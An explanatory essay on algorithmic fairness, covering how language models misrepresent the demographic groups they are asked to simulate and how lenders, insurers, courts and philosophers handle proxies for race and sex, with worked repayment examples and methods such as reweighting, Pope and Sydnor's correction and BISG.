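Researchers and companies sometimes ask a language model to answer a survey or test a product as, for example, a Black woman or a person with impaired vision. This amounts to asking for a profile of the group, presented as one person. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared answers from four models, including GPT-4, with answers from 3,200 people. Some answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

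The models' answers often resembled those of outsiders imitating a group more than those of its members. Asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model wrote that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". A likely reason is that writers seldom state their own identity, so text that mentions blind people is often by someone who can see. The problem was also common for nonbinary people, and for white people on questions about what it is like to belong to the group. People of other races may mention whiteness more often than white people do.

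The models also flattened groups by giving less varied answers than real members did. Wang and colleagues blame the way training rewards likely text, but that can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 70% of a group would give one answer and 30% another. If the model gives the first answer with probability $q$, its average training loss is

$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q = 0.7$. A perfectly trained model would keep the minority's answer. Variety can disappear later, when someone sets the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. At a temperature of 0.5, the 70–30 split becomes about 84–16, and at zero everyone gives the majority's answer. Further training on human ratings may also reduce variety.

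Newer studies find similar problems. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that the nonbinary people they simulated described themselves in especially similar ways. Simulated Hispanic people answered in a language other than English up to 10.5% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* found that five models differed systematically from 193 people on stereotypes of 50 groups defined by combinations of identities.

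When Wang and colleagues replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers often moved closer to those of real Black participants, though a gap remained. A name is closer to how identity usually appears in text, since writers sign their names more often than they state their race. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied, but not as varied as people's.

Rennard (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found that models have "a budget of one to two dimensions" when they simulate people who combine several identities. A prompt that lists someone's race, sex, age, disability and region might therefore produce a character shaped mostly by one or two of these.

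Even a varied and accurate simulation would treat race or sex as the main reason people think differently, a mistake that *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* calls "essentializing identities". When a company only wants a wide range of reactions to a product, Wang and colleagues suggest describing the simulated users by their behavior or political views rather than by race or sex.

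## Does removing proxies work, or must race and sex be used openly?

A company that wants to stop its model from relying on race can delete features, change the model, or change the data the model learns from. Most methods that work better than deleting the race column require developers to have that column while they build or check the model. Many companies don't have data on race, and for most loans other than mortgages, US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants about it.

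The methods are easier to compare if we extend the earlier example of two zip codes. Each group still has 500 applicants, and group A still repays more often than group B. Now suppose a large employer in zip 1 makes everyone who lives there 2 percentage points more likely to repay.

| | Group A | Group B | Average repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zip 1 | 400 people, 92% repay | 100 people, 82% repay | 90% |
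| Zip 2 | 100 people, 90% repay | 400 people, 80% repay | 82% |

Zip code is still a proxy for group, but it now also contains a little real information about repayment.

### Deleting the column

If the lender deletes the group column, the model predicts 90% in zip 1 and 82% in zip 2. Only 2 points of this 8-point gap come from the employer, and the other 6 come from the larger share of group A in zip 1. If the lender also deletes zip code, the model predicts 86% for everyone, which removes the proxy but also loses the 2 points that come from the employer.

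Removing sensitive attributes can still leave large gaps in approval rates between groups. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. A simple regression model without sensitive attributes approved applicants from a marginalized group, defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic status, at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. Among applicants who would have repaid, the group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower.

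The simple model had an AUC of 0.734, which means that about 73% of the time it rated a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. A neural network that also excluded sensitive attributes had a higher AUC, 0.792, but a lower approval ratio, 0.58.

These ratios don't show how much of the gap came from proxies, because the groups may also differ in how often they default. For this reason, the French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), separates disparity, bias and discrimination. It says a disparity can be found by measurement, but calling it discrimination also requires judging what is acceptable in the context.

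### Screening out correlated features

A lender can also test how strongly each feature is related to race and delete those above some limit. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites interviews in which lenders described combining statistical checks with human judgment and keeping green, yellow and red lists of variables. Regulators have given them no firm limit. A strict one would leave few features, since Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, found that nearly all the inputs to predictive algorithms are correlated with race.

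A strong proxy can also have a low overall correlation with group membership. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group made up 20% of the population but 78% of the people in one narrow range of a feature's values. The overall correlation was only 0.02 because the feature was uninformative about membership outside that range. A flexible model could still single out the people within the range.

Sharma's test of proxy capacity looks for these pockets. It sorts people by the feature, divides them into, say, ten equal bins, and finds the bin with the largest share of the group. The feature fails if that share reaches

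$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of everyone and $B$ is how many times a bin must multiply the odds of membership. With $B = 19$, the limit is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A single limit of 95% for both would almost never flag a proxy for the smaller group.

The choice of $B$ can decide the result. In Californian census data, Sharma's test flagged low education as a proxy for the census category "some other race". That category made up 11.7% of the data but at least 29% of the people without a high school diploma. The test's limit for that share was 28% because Sharma had set $B$ to 3. If $B$ had been 19, as in the simulations, the limit would have been 72%.

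Sharma also proposes adjusting a flagged feature instead of deleting it. A second model, trained with race data, uses each person's other features to calculate a correction, which the lender adds to the flagged feature. In the census data, deleting education lowered the AUC for predicting who earned over $50,000 from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjustment avoided about three-quarters of that loss while cutting the largest share in any bin from 29% to 16%.

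The adjusted feature passes the test by itself, but the final model also receives the features used to compute the correction. A flexible enough model could compute the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature, so the method guarantees less than it seems to. Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and still reveal race when combined. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

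### Which coefficients move?

Auditors use the coefficient-shift test to check whether a feature predicts the outcome partly because it predicts race. They fit a regression without race, then add race and measure how much the feature's coefficient (its weight in the model) changes.

In the two zip codes, living in zip 1 has a coefficient of 8 points without the group column. With the group column, it falls to 2. The change follows a standard formula,

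$$\phi - \phi' = \kappa\,\delta$$

where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the feature's coefficients without and with race, $\kappa$ is the coefficient on race, and $\delta$ is how much the feature predicts race once the other features are accounted for. Group A makes up 80% of zip 1 and 20% of zip 2, so $\delta$ is 0.6. The coefficient on group is 10 points, and 10 × 0.6 gives the 6 points that disappear. A feature that predicts race but has no such shift, because race adds nothing to the prediction, passes.

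*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* applies the test to ProPublica's quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers. It compares the coefficient on recorded claims before and after adding a variable to the regression for whether white residents are a minority in the zip code. The usual calculation of statistical significance flagged none of the insurers, because it treats the two regressions as if they used separate samples. Both use the same prices, so their errors largely cancel when one coefficient is subtracted from the other. After correcting for this, the paper found a significant shift at all 34 insurers. The shift exceeded 10% of the original coefficient, the paper's threshold for a meaningful change, at 16 of them, and the largest was 22%.

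The feature flagged in that finding is average claims, which insurers are supposed to take into account. A shift shows that claims and racial makeup overlap in explaining prices, but it doesn't show that any insurer used claims to identify minority neighborhoods. The insurers may not have used the state's claims figures at all.

### Pope and Sydnor's method

The same pair of regressions suggests a repair. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed using race to find the right weights for the other features, then ignoring differences in race when making predictions. The method has three steps:

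1. Train the model on all the features, including race. In the example, the model learns that living in zip 1 is worth 2 points and belonging to group A is worth 10.
2. Keep those weights, including the weight on race.
3. When scoring an applicant, enter the same value for race whoever the applicant is, such as the population average.

If $X$ stands for the other features and $A$ for race, the model trains on the first equation and predicts with the second:

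$$Y = \alpha + \beta X + \kappa A + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \hat{Y} = \alpha + \beta X + \kappa \bar{A}$$

Half the applicants belong to group A, so $\bar{A}$ is 0.5 and everyone gets 5 of the 10 points. The prediction is 87% in zip 1 and 85% in zip 2, and the 2-point difference comes entirely from the employer.

The last column of this table gives the typical gap, in percentage points, between the predictions and the true repayment rates of people in the same group and zip code.

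| Model | Zip 1 | Zip 2 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group column deleted | 90% | 82% | 4.0 |
| Group column and zip code deleted | 86% | 86% | 5.7 |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | 87% | 85% | 5.0 |

This agrees with Pope and Sydnor's claim that their method removes proxy effects and predicts better than banning the disputed feature. Their method still predicts worse than the model that uses the proxy, because it scores every member of group A 5 points too low and every member of group B 5 points too high. A lender that wanted to maximize profit would prefer the model with the proxy.

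If the same race is entered for everyone, the choice of race changes the size of the model's predictions but not how it ranks people. Hospitals that deleted the race factor from the old kidney formula were in effect entering "not Black" for everyone, which made the estimates of kidney function for Black patients much too low.

The method works well when race adds the same amount to everyone's prediction. It works less well when a feature predicts the outcome differently for different groups, as family history did in the colorectal cancer model, because entering an average value for race gives that feature an average weight.

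Yang and Dobbie tested algorithms with a similar purpose on decisions about which defendants to detain. They separate the direct effect of race, from a model using the race column, from its proxy effects, which come through correlated features. They found that both of their proposed algorithms substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms. This is evidence that proxy effects can be large in criminal justice, although both algorithms still use arrests as the label, which is doubtful.

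### Replacing part of a model

Other methods examine the parts of a trained model. Datta and colleagues break the model into components, such as the branches of a decision tree. When a component both reveals the protected attribute and strongly affects the output, a person decides whether it has a legitimate purpose. If it doesn't, the method replaces it with a constant.

In their earlier example of the bank that preferred lukewarm applicants from mostly Black zip codes, the harmful component checks whether the zip code is mostly white. If it is replaced with a constant "yes", the bank approves keen applicants everywhere. The approval rate stays at 50% in every zip code, so comparing rates by race would reveal neither the discrimination nor the repair.

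*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, extends the idea to regression, where the harmful component may be a combination of several features that look harmless separately. Screening features one at a time can miss such a combination. But an auditor needs a record of people's race and access to the inside of the model, which outsiders seldom have. Replacing the component with a constant also discards whatever legitimate information it contained.

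### Hiding race from the model

Adversarial training trains two models against each other. The first turns each person's features into a new set of numbers, called a representation, and uses it to predict the outcome. The second, the adversary, predicts race from the representation. Training adjusts the first model to predict the outcome accurately and to make the adversary's predictions of race less accurate.

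Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, used law school records to test models that predicted from admission test scores and college grades whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. An ordinary model's scores separated white from nonwhite students (AUC 0.89) far better than they separated students with above-median grades from the rest (AUC 0.63).

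Training against race cut the correlation between the scores and race from 0.39 to 0.10. If scores follow a bell curve within each group, a correlation of 0.10 means an AUC for race of roughly 0.6. The scores also became less useful, as their correlation with first-year grades fell from 0.22 to 0.16, and with passing the bar exam from 0.29 to 0.14.

Coston then applied a stricter test. For each possible outcome, she converted the scores into the best available probabilities and checked whether they predicted race less well than they predicted grades and bar passage. No model passed for race, including the one trained against it. Both models she tested for gender passed, but the ordinary model's scores already had almost no connection with gender.

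The failure on race is weaker evidence than it appears, because 93% of students in these data are white, which makes race easy to predict without any information about a student. Predicting a 93% chance of being white for every student gives an average error of 0.25 on the scale Coston used (log loss). For an evenly split outcome, such as above-median grades, predicting a 50% chance for every student gives an error of 0.69. A model with no information about race could therefore still fail. The AUC of 0.89 is better evidence against the ordinary model, because the share of white students doesn't affect it.

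Coston recommends that developers whose model fails reconsider what they are trying to predict, rather than adjust the model until it passes. That may mean choosing a better label or not predicting the outcome at all.

Hiding race completely also discards useful information in the zip code example. Zip code is the only feature and it reveals group, so a representation that reveals nothing about group can't contain zip code. Everyone gets 86%, just as if the lender had deleted zip code.

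### Reweighting the data

Reweighting leaves the features alone and changes how much each past case counts in training. The usual weight for a person in group $g$ with outcome $y$ is

$$w(g, y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g, y)}$$

This gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated. In the example, a member of group B who repaid counts as 1.07 people and one who defaulted counts as 0.71. In group A, the weights are 0.94 for those who repaid and 1.67 for those who defaulted. After weighting, both groups repay 86% of the time.

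A model trained without the group column on these weighted data predicts 86.7% in zip 1 and 85.3% in zip 2. These predictions are close to those from Pope and Sydnor's method, with slightly larger errors. Weighting the data requires everyone's group during training, but not when the lender scores a new applicant.

For the southern European lender, reweighting raised the approval ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 but lowered AUC by 1.1 points. In 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one person who repaid, the model would therefore put about 11 more pairs in the wrong order. Alcarva's adversarially trained model had a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, making it both more accurate and more equal than the simple regression.

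These are encouraging results from one lender. A small loss of AUC can still matter to a lender with thin profits, and a better ratio doesn't show whether the additional borrowers could repay.

### Checking for harm without racial data

Every method described so far except plain deletion requires data on people's race at some stage, and so does checking whether deletion worked. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to record the race and ethnicity of mortgage applicants. For other loans, a rule meant to prevent discrimination generally bars lenders from collecting this data, even though it would reveal discrimination.

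Auditors usually get around this with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with how common each race is among people with a given surname, then adjusts for where the person lives:

$$p_r = \frac{n_r\,a_r}{\sum_k n_k\,a_k}$$

Here $p_r$ is the estimated probability that the person is of race $r$, $n_r$ is the share of people with that surname who are of race $r$, and $a_r$ is the share of all people of race $r$ who live in the person's area. The sum runs over every race.

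Suppose someone named Smith, a surname whose holders are 23% Black and 71% white, lives in an area whose share of the country's Black population is five times its share of the white population. Leaving out other groups, the probability that this person is Black is

$$\frac{0.23 \times 5}{0.23 \times 5 + 0.71 \times 1} \approx 0.62$$

The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This isn't quite true, since relatives with the same surname often live near one another. A newer version also uses first names.

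In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally to pay $80 million over the prices it charged minority borrowers for car loans, in a case that relied on race estimated with BISG. Republican staff of a House committee called the method "junk science". Insurance regulators are now considering it too. Colorado's draft testing rules and New York's guidance both allow insurers to estimate race.

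### How BISG's errors distort an audit

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* checks these estimates against the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. It uses the version with first names and assigns each voter to the most likely group. This method classified 32% of Black voters as white and 7% of white voters as Black. Of the voters it labeled Black, 74% had reported being Black.

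The paper then matched each voter with the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. The average was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters using the race voters reported, and $3.42 higher using estimated race.

Two kinds of error bias this result in opposite directions. The first is mislabeled race. About a quarter of the people labeled Black weren't Black, and 11% of those labeled white were Black, so each group's average moved toward the other's. This error alone would have shrunk the gap to $1.71.

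The second error depends on where people live. The method tends to assign people to the majority race of their area, so it labels many Black residents of white neighborhoods as white and many white residents of Black neighborhoods as Black. People labeled Black are therefore more likely than actual Black voters to live in Black neighborhoods, where premiums are higher. In North Carolina, this error more than offset the mixing.

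For Asian voters, using estimated race made the gap look too small, $1.77 instead of $2.04. An auditor therefore can't assume that errors in estimated race always hide discrimination or always exaggerate it. Even after accounting for age, sex and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–white gap was still overstated, at $2.27 by estimated race compared with $1.74 by stated race.

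The second error is probably smaller in many other audits than in this study. The study's premiums varied only by zip code, age and sex, so mistakes about location had an unusually large effect. A lender's prices, for example, also depend on each borrower's finances.

An auditor can't reliably use BISG to test whether zip code is a proxy for race, because BISG estimates race partly from address. Sharma warns that his correction for errors in estimated race fails in this case.

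An auditor can calculate the range of gaps consistent with the available data instead of treating each estimate of a person's race as a fact, although the range may be too wide to support a conclusion. A trusted third party could also hold people's stated race and run the tests without showing the insurer or lender anyone's race.

### The case for using race and sex openly

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) include mandatory collection and disclosure of protected attributes among possible remedies. They also suggest requiring models that isolate the predictive power of acceptable variables, as Pope and Sydnor's method tries to do.

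Keeping applicants' self-reported race out of a lender's files gives limited protection against deliberate discrimination, because a lender with names and addresses can already estimate race well enough to disadvantage a group. It also makes it harder for an honest lender to find its mistakes. People still have good reasons not to want a lender to know their race, since the data could leak or the lender could use them to discriminate on purpose. Storing the data separately, or with a third party, addresses much of this privacy concern. Many people also decline to answer, and they may differ from those who do.

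The legal objection depends on what a company does with the data. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that automatically gave underrepresented minority applicants 20 points out of 150. Pope and Sydnor's method has little in common with that system, because it gives the same score to two applicants who differ only in race. But it does use race in setting the weights, and Sharma notes that courts haven't settled whether such uses are lawful. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that designers can take race into account in many ways and that only some of them discriminate. On this view, a court should ask whether a particular method discriminates before demanding the heavy justification that affirmative action requires.

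Misclassification is harder to avoid. A person may not fit any of the boxes on a form, and a broad category can hide a disadvantaged group. Errors in recorded race also make the corrections less effective. If a lender trains Pope and Sydnor's model on estimated race, it will tend to give race too little weight and leave part of the proxy effect in zip code. Still, a method that needs race only in training is less exposed to these errors than one that chooses each applicant's formula by the box they ticked.

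Using race or sex to score individuals can make predictions more accurate without helping the disadvantaged group. In Coots and colleagues' model of personal loans, adding race and sex lowered women's estimated risk but raised that of Black borrowers, who would probably have paid more. In the colorectal cancer model, by contrast, a higher estimated risk could bring Black patients an earlier test.

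The case for using race to build and check models is therefore much stronger than the case for using it to decide what someone pays. A lender could use race to build and check its model without ever entering an applicant's own race into the pricing formula.

### When the outcome has unjust causes

All these repairs take the recorded outcome as given. That can cause trouble when the record is biased, because you can't tell from a regression whether a coefficient on race reflects a real difference or a biased label. It causes a different problem when the record is accurate.

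In an earlier version of the example, the lender records savings, so neither zip code nor group improves the predictions. People with savings repay 95% of the time and people without them 75%. Suppose only 25% of group B have savings, compared with 75% of group A, because lenders refused mortgages to group B's grandparents. The coefficient-shift test detects no proxy in zip code, and Pope and Sydnor's method changes nothing. With the 85% cutoff, the lender still approves 75% of group A and 25% of group B.

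Reweighting changes the predictions only slightly, from 95% and 75% to about 93% and 77%, which doesn't change any decisions. Hiding group completely would equalize approvals, but only by ignoring savings, so everyone would get a prediction of 85% and a loan. Of the 375 members of group B without savings, about 94 would default, compared with about 31 of the 125 in group A. Those borrowers would owe money they couldn't repay, and the default would be on their credit records the next time they applied.

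## When does relying on a proxy count as discrimination?

A lender that looks only at savings, as in the last example, still learns something about an applicant's group, and the difference in savings between the groups has an unjust history. Yet many people who would call zip code a proxy for group would hesitate to call savings one.

Gabbrielle Johnson, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, named this difficulty in a 2025 paper, "The Hard Proxy Problem". The paper distinguishes the practical problem, that a model picks up new substitutes for race as developers delete the old ones, from the hard problem of explaining what makes something a substitute for race. Correlation with race and use by a model aren't enough to make a feature a proxy, because income correlates with race and most credit models rely on it.

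### Usefulness, history and intention

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which a neutral practice helps the company at least partly because it harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intends this. In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that wants African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are strong predictors of certain cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. If the model already had each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably add nothing, so the insurer is using membership as a proxy for genes.

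The higher price would also fall mostly on Black customers, but Prince and Schwarcz don't think the insurer is using membership as a proxy for race. Membership would predict claims just as well among people of the same race, so the insurer gains nothing from the racial disparity.

Johnson instead defines a proxy by its history, as Hellman (2025) explains in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*. On this account, a feature is a proxy if discrimination against a protected group began the chain of causes that led the feature to pick out the people it does. The feature doesn't have to correlate with the group today.

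The Supreme Court has looked at what the decision maker intended. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a state law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs. The military had kept women out of most positions, and 97.7% of veterans were men, so legislators must have known the preference would favor men. The Court held that the law would count as sex discrimination only if legislators had chosen it at least partly "because of" its effect on women, and not merely "in spite of" it.

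### Three cases

Hellman tests these accounts on two invented cases. In the first, which she calls unintentional redlining, a bank trains a model without data on race. The model uses zip code to predict repayment, and the bank turns away a disproportionate share of Black and Latino borrowers. In the second, which simplifies Prince and Schwarcz's example, a life insurer's model considers whether applicants belong to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. Hellman assumes the law bars the insurer from using genetic information, though the actual federal ban covers health insurers and employers, and state rules for life insurers vary.

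The table also includes the veterans' preference. Hellman doesn't apply Prince and Schwarcz's account or Johnson's to that case, so the entries for those two accounts follow from the accounts' definitions.

| Is it a proxy? | Zip code, for race | Facebook group, for genes | Veteran status, for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince and Schwarcz | Depends on the reading | Yes | No |
| Johnson | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
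| *Feeney* | No | No | No |

Hellman takes Prince and Schwarcz to mean that a proxy predicts the outcome only because it tracks the protected attribute. On that reading, zip code isn't a proxy for race, because it also tracks wealth and income and would still predict repayment among people of the same race. But Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part", which covers many more variables. In the earlier example with the large employer, living in zip 1 raised predicted repayment by 8 points, 6 from group membership and 2 from the employer. Zip code in that example is therefore a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's wording but not under Hellman's reading of it.

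Under their definition, whether a variable counts as a proxy also depends on what else the lender knows. In the version of the example without the employer, once the lender records savings, zip code stops being a proxy, even though applicants' zip codes haven't changed, because it no longer adds anything to the prediction.

Johnson's account fits redlining well, because covenants, racial zoning and the real estate agents' code all helped determine who lived where, however much the federal maps added. It fits the Facebook group less well, because people with a genetic disease, and their families and friends, would probably look for each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them. The account may also be too broad. Group B has less saved because of past discrimination, so savings would count as a proxy in the example above, and income would often count in the United States.

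The two definitions give the opposite results for the veterans' preference. Massachusetts wanted to reward military service, and the fact that the preference went mostly to men didn't help it do that. Prince and Schwarcz's definition therefore doesn't cover the preference. Johnson's does, because the military's exclusion of women explains why nearly all veterans were men.

Under the intention test, none of the three cases involves a proxy. Almost no variable in machine learning would count as one either, because people rarely choose a variable for its effect on a group. Swisher calls the doctrine "essentially useless" for algorithms. The doctrine still applies to a person who deliberately chooses a variable to keep a group out.

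### Hellman's answer

Hellman doubts that more examples would show which account is right, because people use the word "proxy" in all these ways. Johnson offers her theory as a description of what proxies are, but Hellman points out that Johnson chooses between cases partly by whether they feel "morally dubious". That looks more like a judgment about how to treat the variable.

In Hellman's sense, calling zip code a proxy for race means claiming that we should treat a decision based on zip code as if it were based on race. She thinks this judgment is what people care about. It means that the bank needs as strong a justification for using zip code as it would need for using race, but it doesn't make the decision wrong.

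Whether to treat one thing as another depends on the purpose, and Hellman uses voting as an example. Sarah can't attend a club meeting, so she signs a form that lets Paul vote for her. Paul is her proxy whether or not they usually agree. Suppose instead that the club's president picks who votes in Sarah's place, and Sarah has no control over the vote. That person may count as her proxy under the rules, but there is no good reason to treat the vote as hers, since voting is meant to let people make their own choices.

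A theory of proxy discrimination needs an account of what discrimination is. Hellman describes two accounts, one in which discriminating by race means taking race as one's reason for a decision, and another in which it means that race caused the decision. Suppose Jack sincerely rejects race as a reason in hiring, but unconsciously sees Jamal, who is Black, as less qualified than Jane, who is white. Jack has discriminated by race under the second account but not the first. People who hold the first view will count only the use of deliberately chosen proxies, as in *Feeney*, as proxy discrimination. The second view, which Hellman prefers, is compatible with Johnson's account and with Prince and Schwarcz's.

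The theory must also explain why the law protects race and sex but not, for example, the first letter of a surname. Hellman argues that treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them. On this view, a variable is a proxy for sex if using it conveys much the same message as using sex.

Hellman applies this to a hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, much as Amazon's abandoned résumé screener reportedly marked down graduates of two women's colleges. She counts attending Wellesley as a proxy for sex because most people know it is a women's college, so excluding its graduates conveys nearly the same thing as excluding women. Zip code is a closer case, but she thinks it plausibly qualifies because people associate refusing loans by neighborhood with race. She doesn't think a college uses a proxy for race when it favors applicants whose parents didn't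 graduate from college to admit more Black and Latino students, because that preference doesn't demean anyone the way a racial preference might.

Hellman's test works better for variables that people recognize than for those a machine learning model is likely to find. Hundreds of details about shopping and phone use might together predict race as well as a zip code does, but a combination that no one has noticed has no public meaning. It would probably not count as a proxy under her test, even though it would exclude the same applicants. Hellman doesn't claim that her paper defends her explanation of why the law protects race and sex, and a different explanation would lead to different results. For example, if the law protects race because racial disadvantage accumulates across lenders, landlords and employers, the unnoticed combination matters as much as the zip code.

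### Is the proxy part of the trait?

All these accounts assume that a proxy is separate from race or sex, which some philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an argument by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann about a model that predicts success in programming partly from whether someone majored in math. Parents, teachers and others steer boys toward math and girls away from it. If that steering is part of what it means to be male or female in a society, a model that uses college majors uses sex, even if its data has no column for sex.

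On this view, it makes little sense to compare a Black and a white applicant who differ only in race, because race consists partly of income, neighborhood and contact with the police. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replies that such comparisons can still work if they concern the signals of race, such as a name on a résumé, rather than race as a whole.

Under Hellman's approach, it matters less whether a trait is a proxy for a protected characteristic or part of it. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, a court should treat the refusal as disability discrimination whether it considers wheelchair use a proxy for disability or a part of disability.

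American courts haven't followed a consistent theory of what counts as a proxy for race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, finds that they have labeled location and ancestry as proxies but have declined to label pending criminal charges, or some hairstyles closely associated with Black people, that way. It argues that no statistical property explains the pattern, and that judges have relied on their own sense of what is racial. Programmers now make the same kind of judgment when they decide which columns to delete from training data, usually with less explanation.

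### Swisher's mutual-information test

Swisher proposes to avoid arguments about individual variables by testing the model's output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $X$ is race and $Y$ is the model's decision, it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

With two equally large groups and a yes-or-no decision, the result ranges from 0 bits, when the decision reveals nothing about race, to 1 bit, when it reveals race completely. Swisher suggests that the law should presume discrimination above some limit, such as 0.1 bits. The company would then have to show a compelling interest and prove that no less discriminatory design would serve that interest.

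In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The four combinations of race and decision have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and each would be 0.25 if race and decision were unrelated. The formula gives

$$2\left(0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25}\right) + 2\left(0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25}\right) \approx 0.278 \text{ bits}$$

The lender that used only zip code had exactly these approval rates. Repeating the calculation for the other versions of that lender shows what the test can and can't distinguish.

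| What the lender knows | Group A approved | Group B approved | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zip code only | 80% | 20% | 0.278 bits |
| Savings | 75% | 25% | 0.189 bits |
| Who would repay | 90% | 80% | 0.014 bits |

A lender with perfect foresight passes easily. The lender that uses savings fails, although savings predict repayment and group membership adds nothing to the prediction once savings are known. Swisher's test would therefore put the burden of justification on a lender that many people would excuse. That may be desirable, since the lender is better placed than an applicant to find out whether another design would work as well. But a high score doesn't show that the lender used a proxy.

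The suggested limit is also generous. A model that approved 60% of one group and 30% of another of the same size would score 0.067 bits and pass, though it would clearly fail the four-fifths test that federal guidelines use in hiring. A small group could fare even worse. A model that rejected every member of a group making up 1% of applicants, and accepted everyone else, would score only 0.081 bits. Swisher mentions a correction, dividing the result by the uncertainty about race. This seems essential, since it would raise the second model's score to 1, the maximum.

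Because the test examines only outputs, it doesn't flag the bank in the earlier example, which preferred lukewarm applicants from mostly Black zip codes. The bank approved applicants of each race at equal rates, so the mutual information between race and approval is zero. The test also requires data on race, which most lenders don't have, although Swisher expects that companies could usually calculate it from the data they already use to train the model.

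The main advantage of Swisher's test is that a plaintiff in court wouldn't have to identify any feature as the cause of the disparity. If the model has a hundred features, she may be unable to identify the cause because the features work together. If she does single out zip code, the employer can reply that it predicts commuting time.

### When a correlated variable is legitimate

The employer's reply about commuting might be true, and banning every variable correlated with race would leave almost nothing to predict with. Fagan would therefore compare models instead of judging a variable alone. If two models predict repayment equally well and only one uses zip code, the lender should use the one without it.

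In Fagan's example of divorced borrowers, suppose the bank finds that records of military service predict default just as accurately as name changes and joint accounts, and are unrelated to marital status. The bank should then switch to those records, even if this produces only one more loan to a divorced applicant. Fagan concedes that such a substitute is unlikely. If marital status strongly predicts default, anything else that predicts default equally well will probably correlate with marital status.

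This roughly matches the common intuition about savings and zip code. A lender that records savings should delete zip code, because it loses no accuracy by doing so, but deleting savings would remove its only information about who will repay. Where a lender has no data on savings, deleting zip code makes its predictions somewhat less accurate, and Fagan suggests that lawmakers could cap how strongly a model's variables may stand in for race. Lawmakers couldn't set that cap from statistics alone, because it would be a compromise between accuracy and equality.

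Official commentary on the federal lending rule used to make a similar distinction. It said that an income requirement for an overdraft might exclude more women and minority applicants, but would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness.

Fagan and Swisher disagree about who should look for better models. Swisher would make the company do it. Fagan would leave it to plaintiffs, because companies have little reason to search hard, but only if plaintiffs can get the data to test alternatives. Without that access, Fagan's rule would protect very few people.

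### Federal policy follows intention

Since 2025, the federal executive branch has moved toward the view that a criterion is a proxy because of the intention behind it. In a July 2025 memorandum that Hellman quotes, Attorney General Pam Bondi told recipients of federal funds that a neutral criterion is an unlawful proxy when someone chooses or uses it in order to help or hurt people because of a trait such as race or sex. Her examples were "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting.

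The memorandum goes further than *Feeney* in one respect. The Supreme Court made intention necessary for a neutral rule to count as deliberate discrimination, but Hellman notes that existing law doesn't make clear whether intention is enough. Bondi treated it as enough, even when the intention is to help a disadvantaged group. On her reading, a college breaks the law if it favors first-generation students in order to admit more Black applicants.

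In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-based admissions preferences, the Supreme Court warned that universities can't do indirectly what they may not do directly. But it let them consider how race has affected an applicant's life. As Fagan explains, a university could reward the courage an applicant showed in overcoming discrimination, provided it would reward the same courage in anyone. A court would find it hard to tell whether the university was rewarding courage or race.

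The CFPB's 2026 lending rule defines unlawful proxies in nearly the same way as Bondi's memorandum. The bank in Hellman's redlining case would therefore not be liable under the rule, because its model came to use zip code without anyone choosing it. A bank that chose a variable because it would bring in more Black borrowers could be liable, even if that variable predicted repayment equally well.

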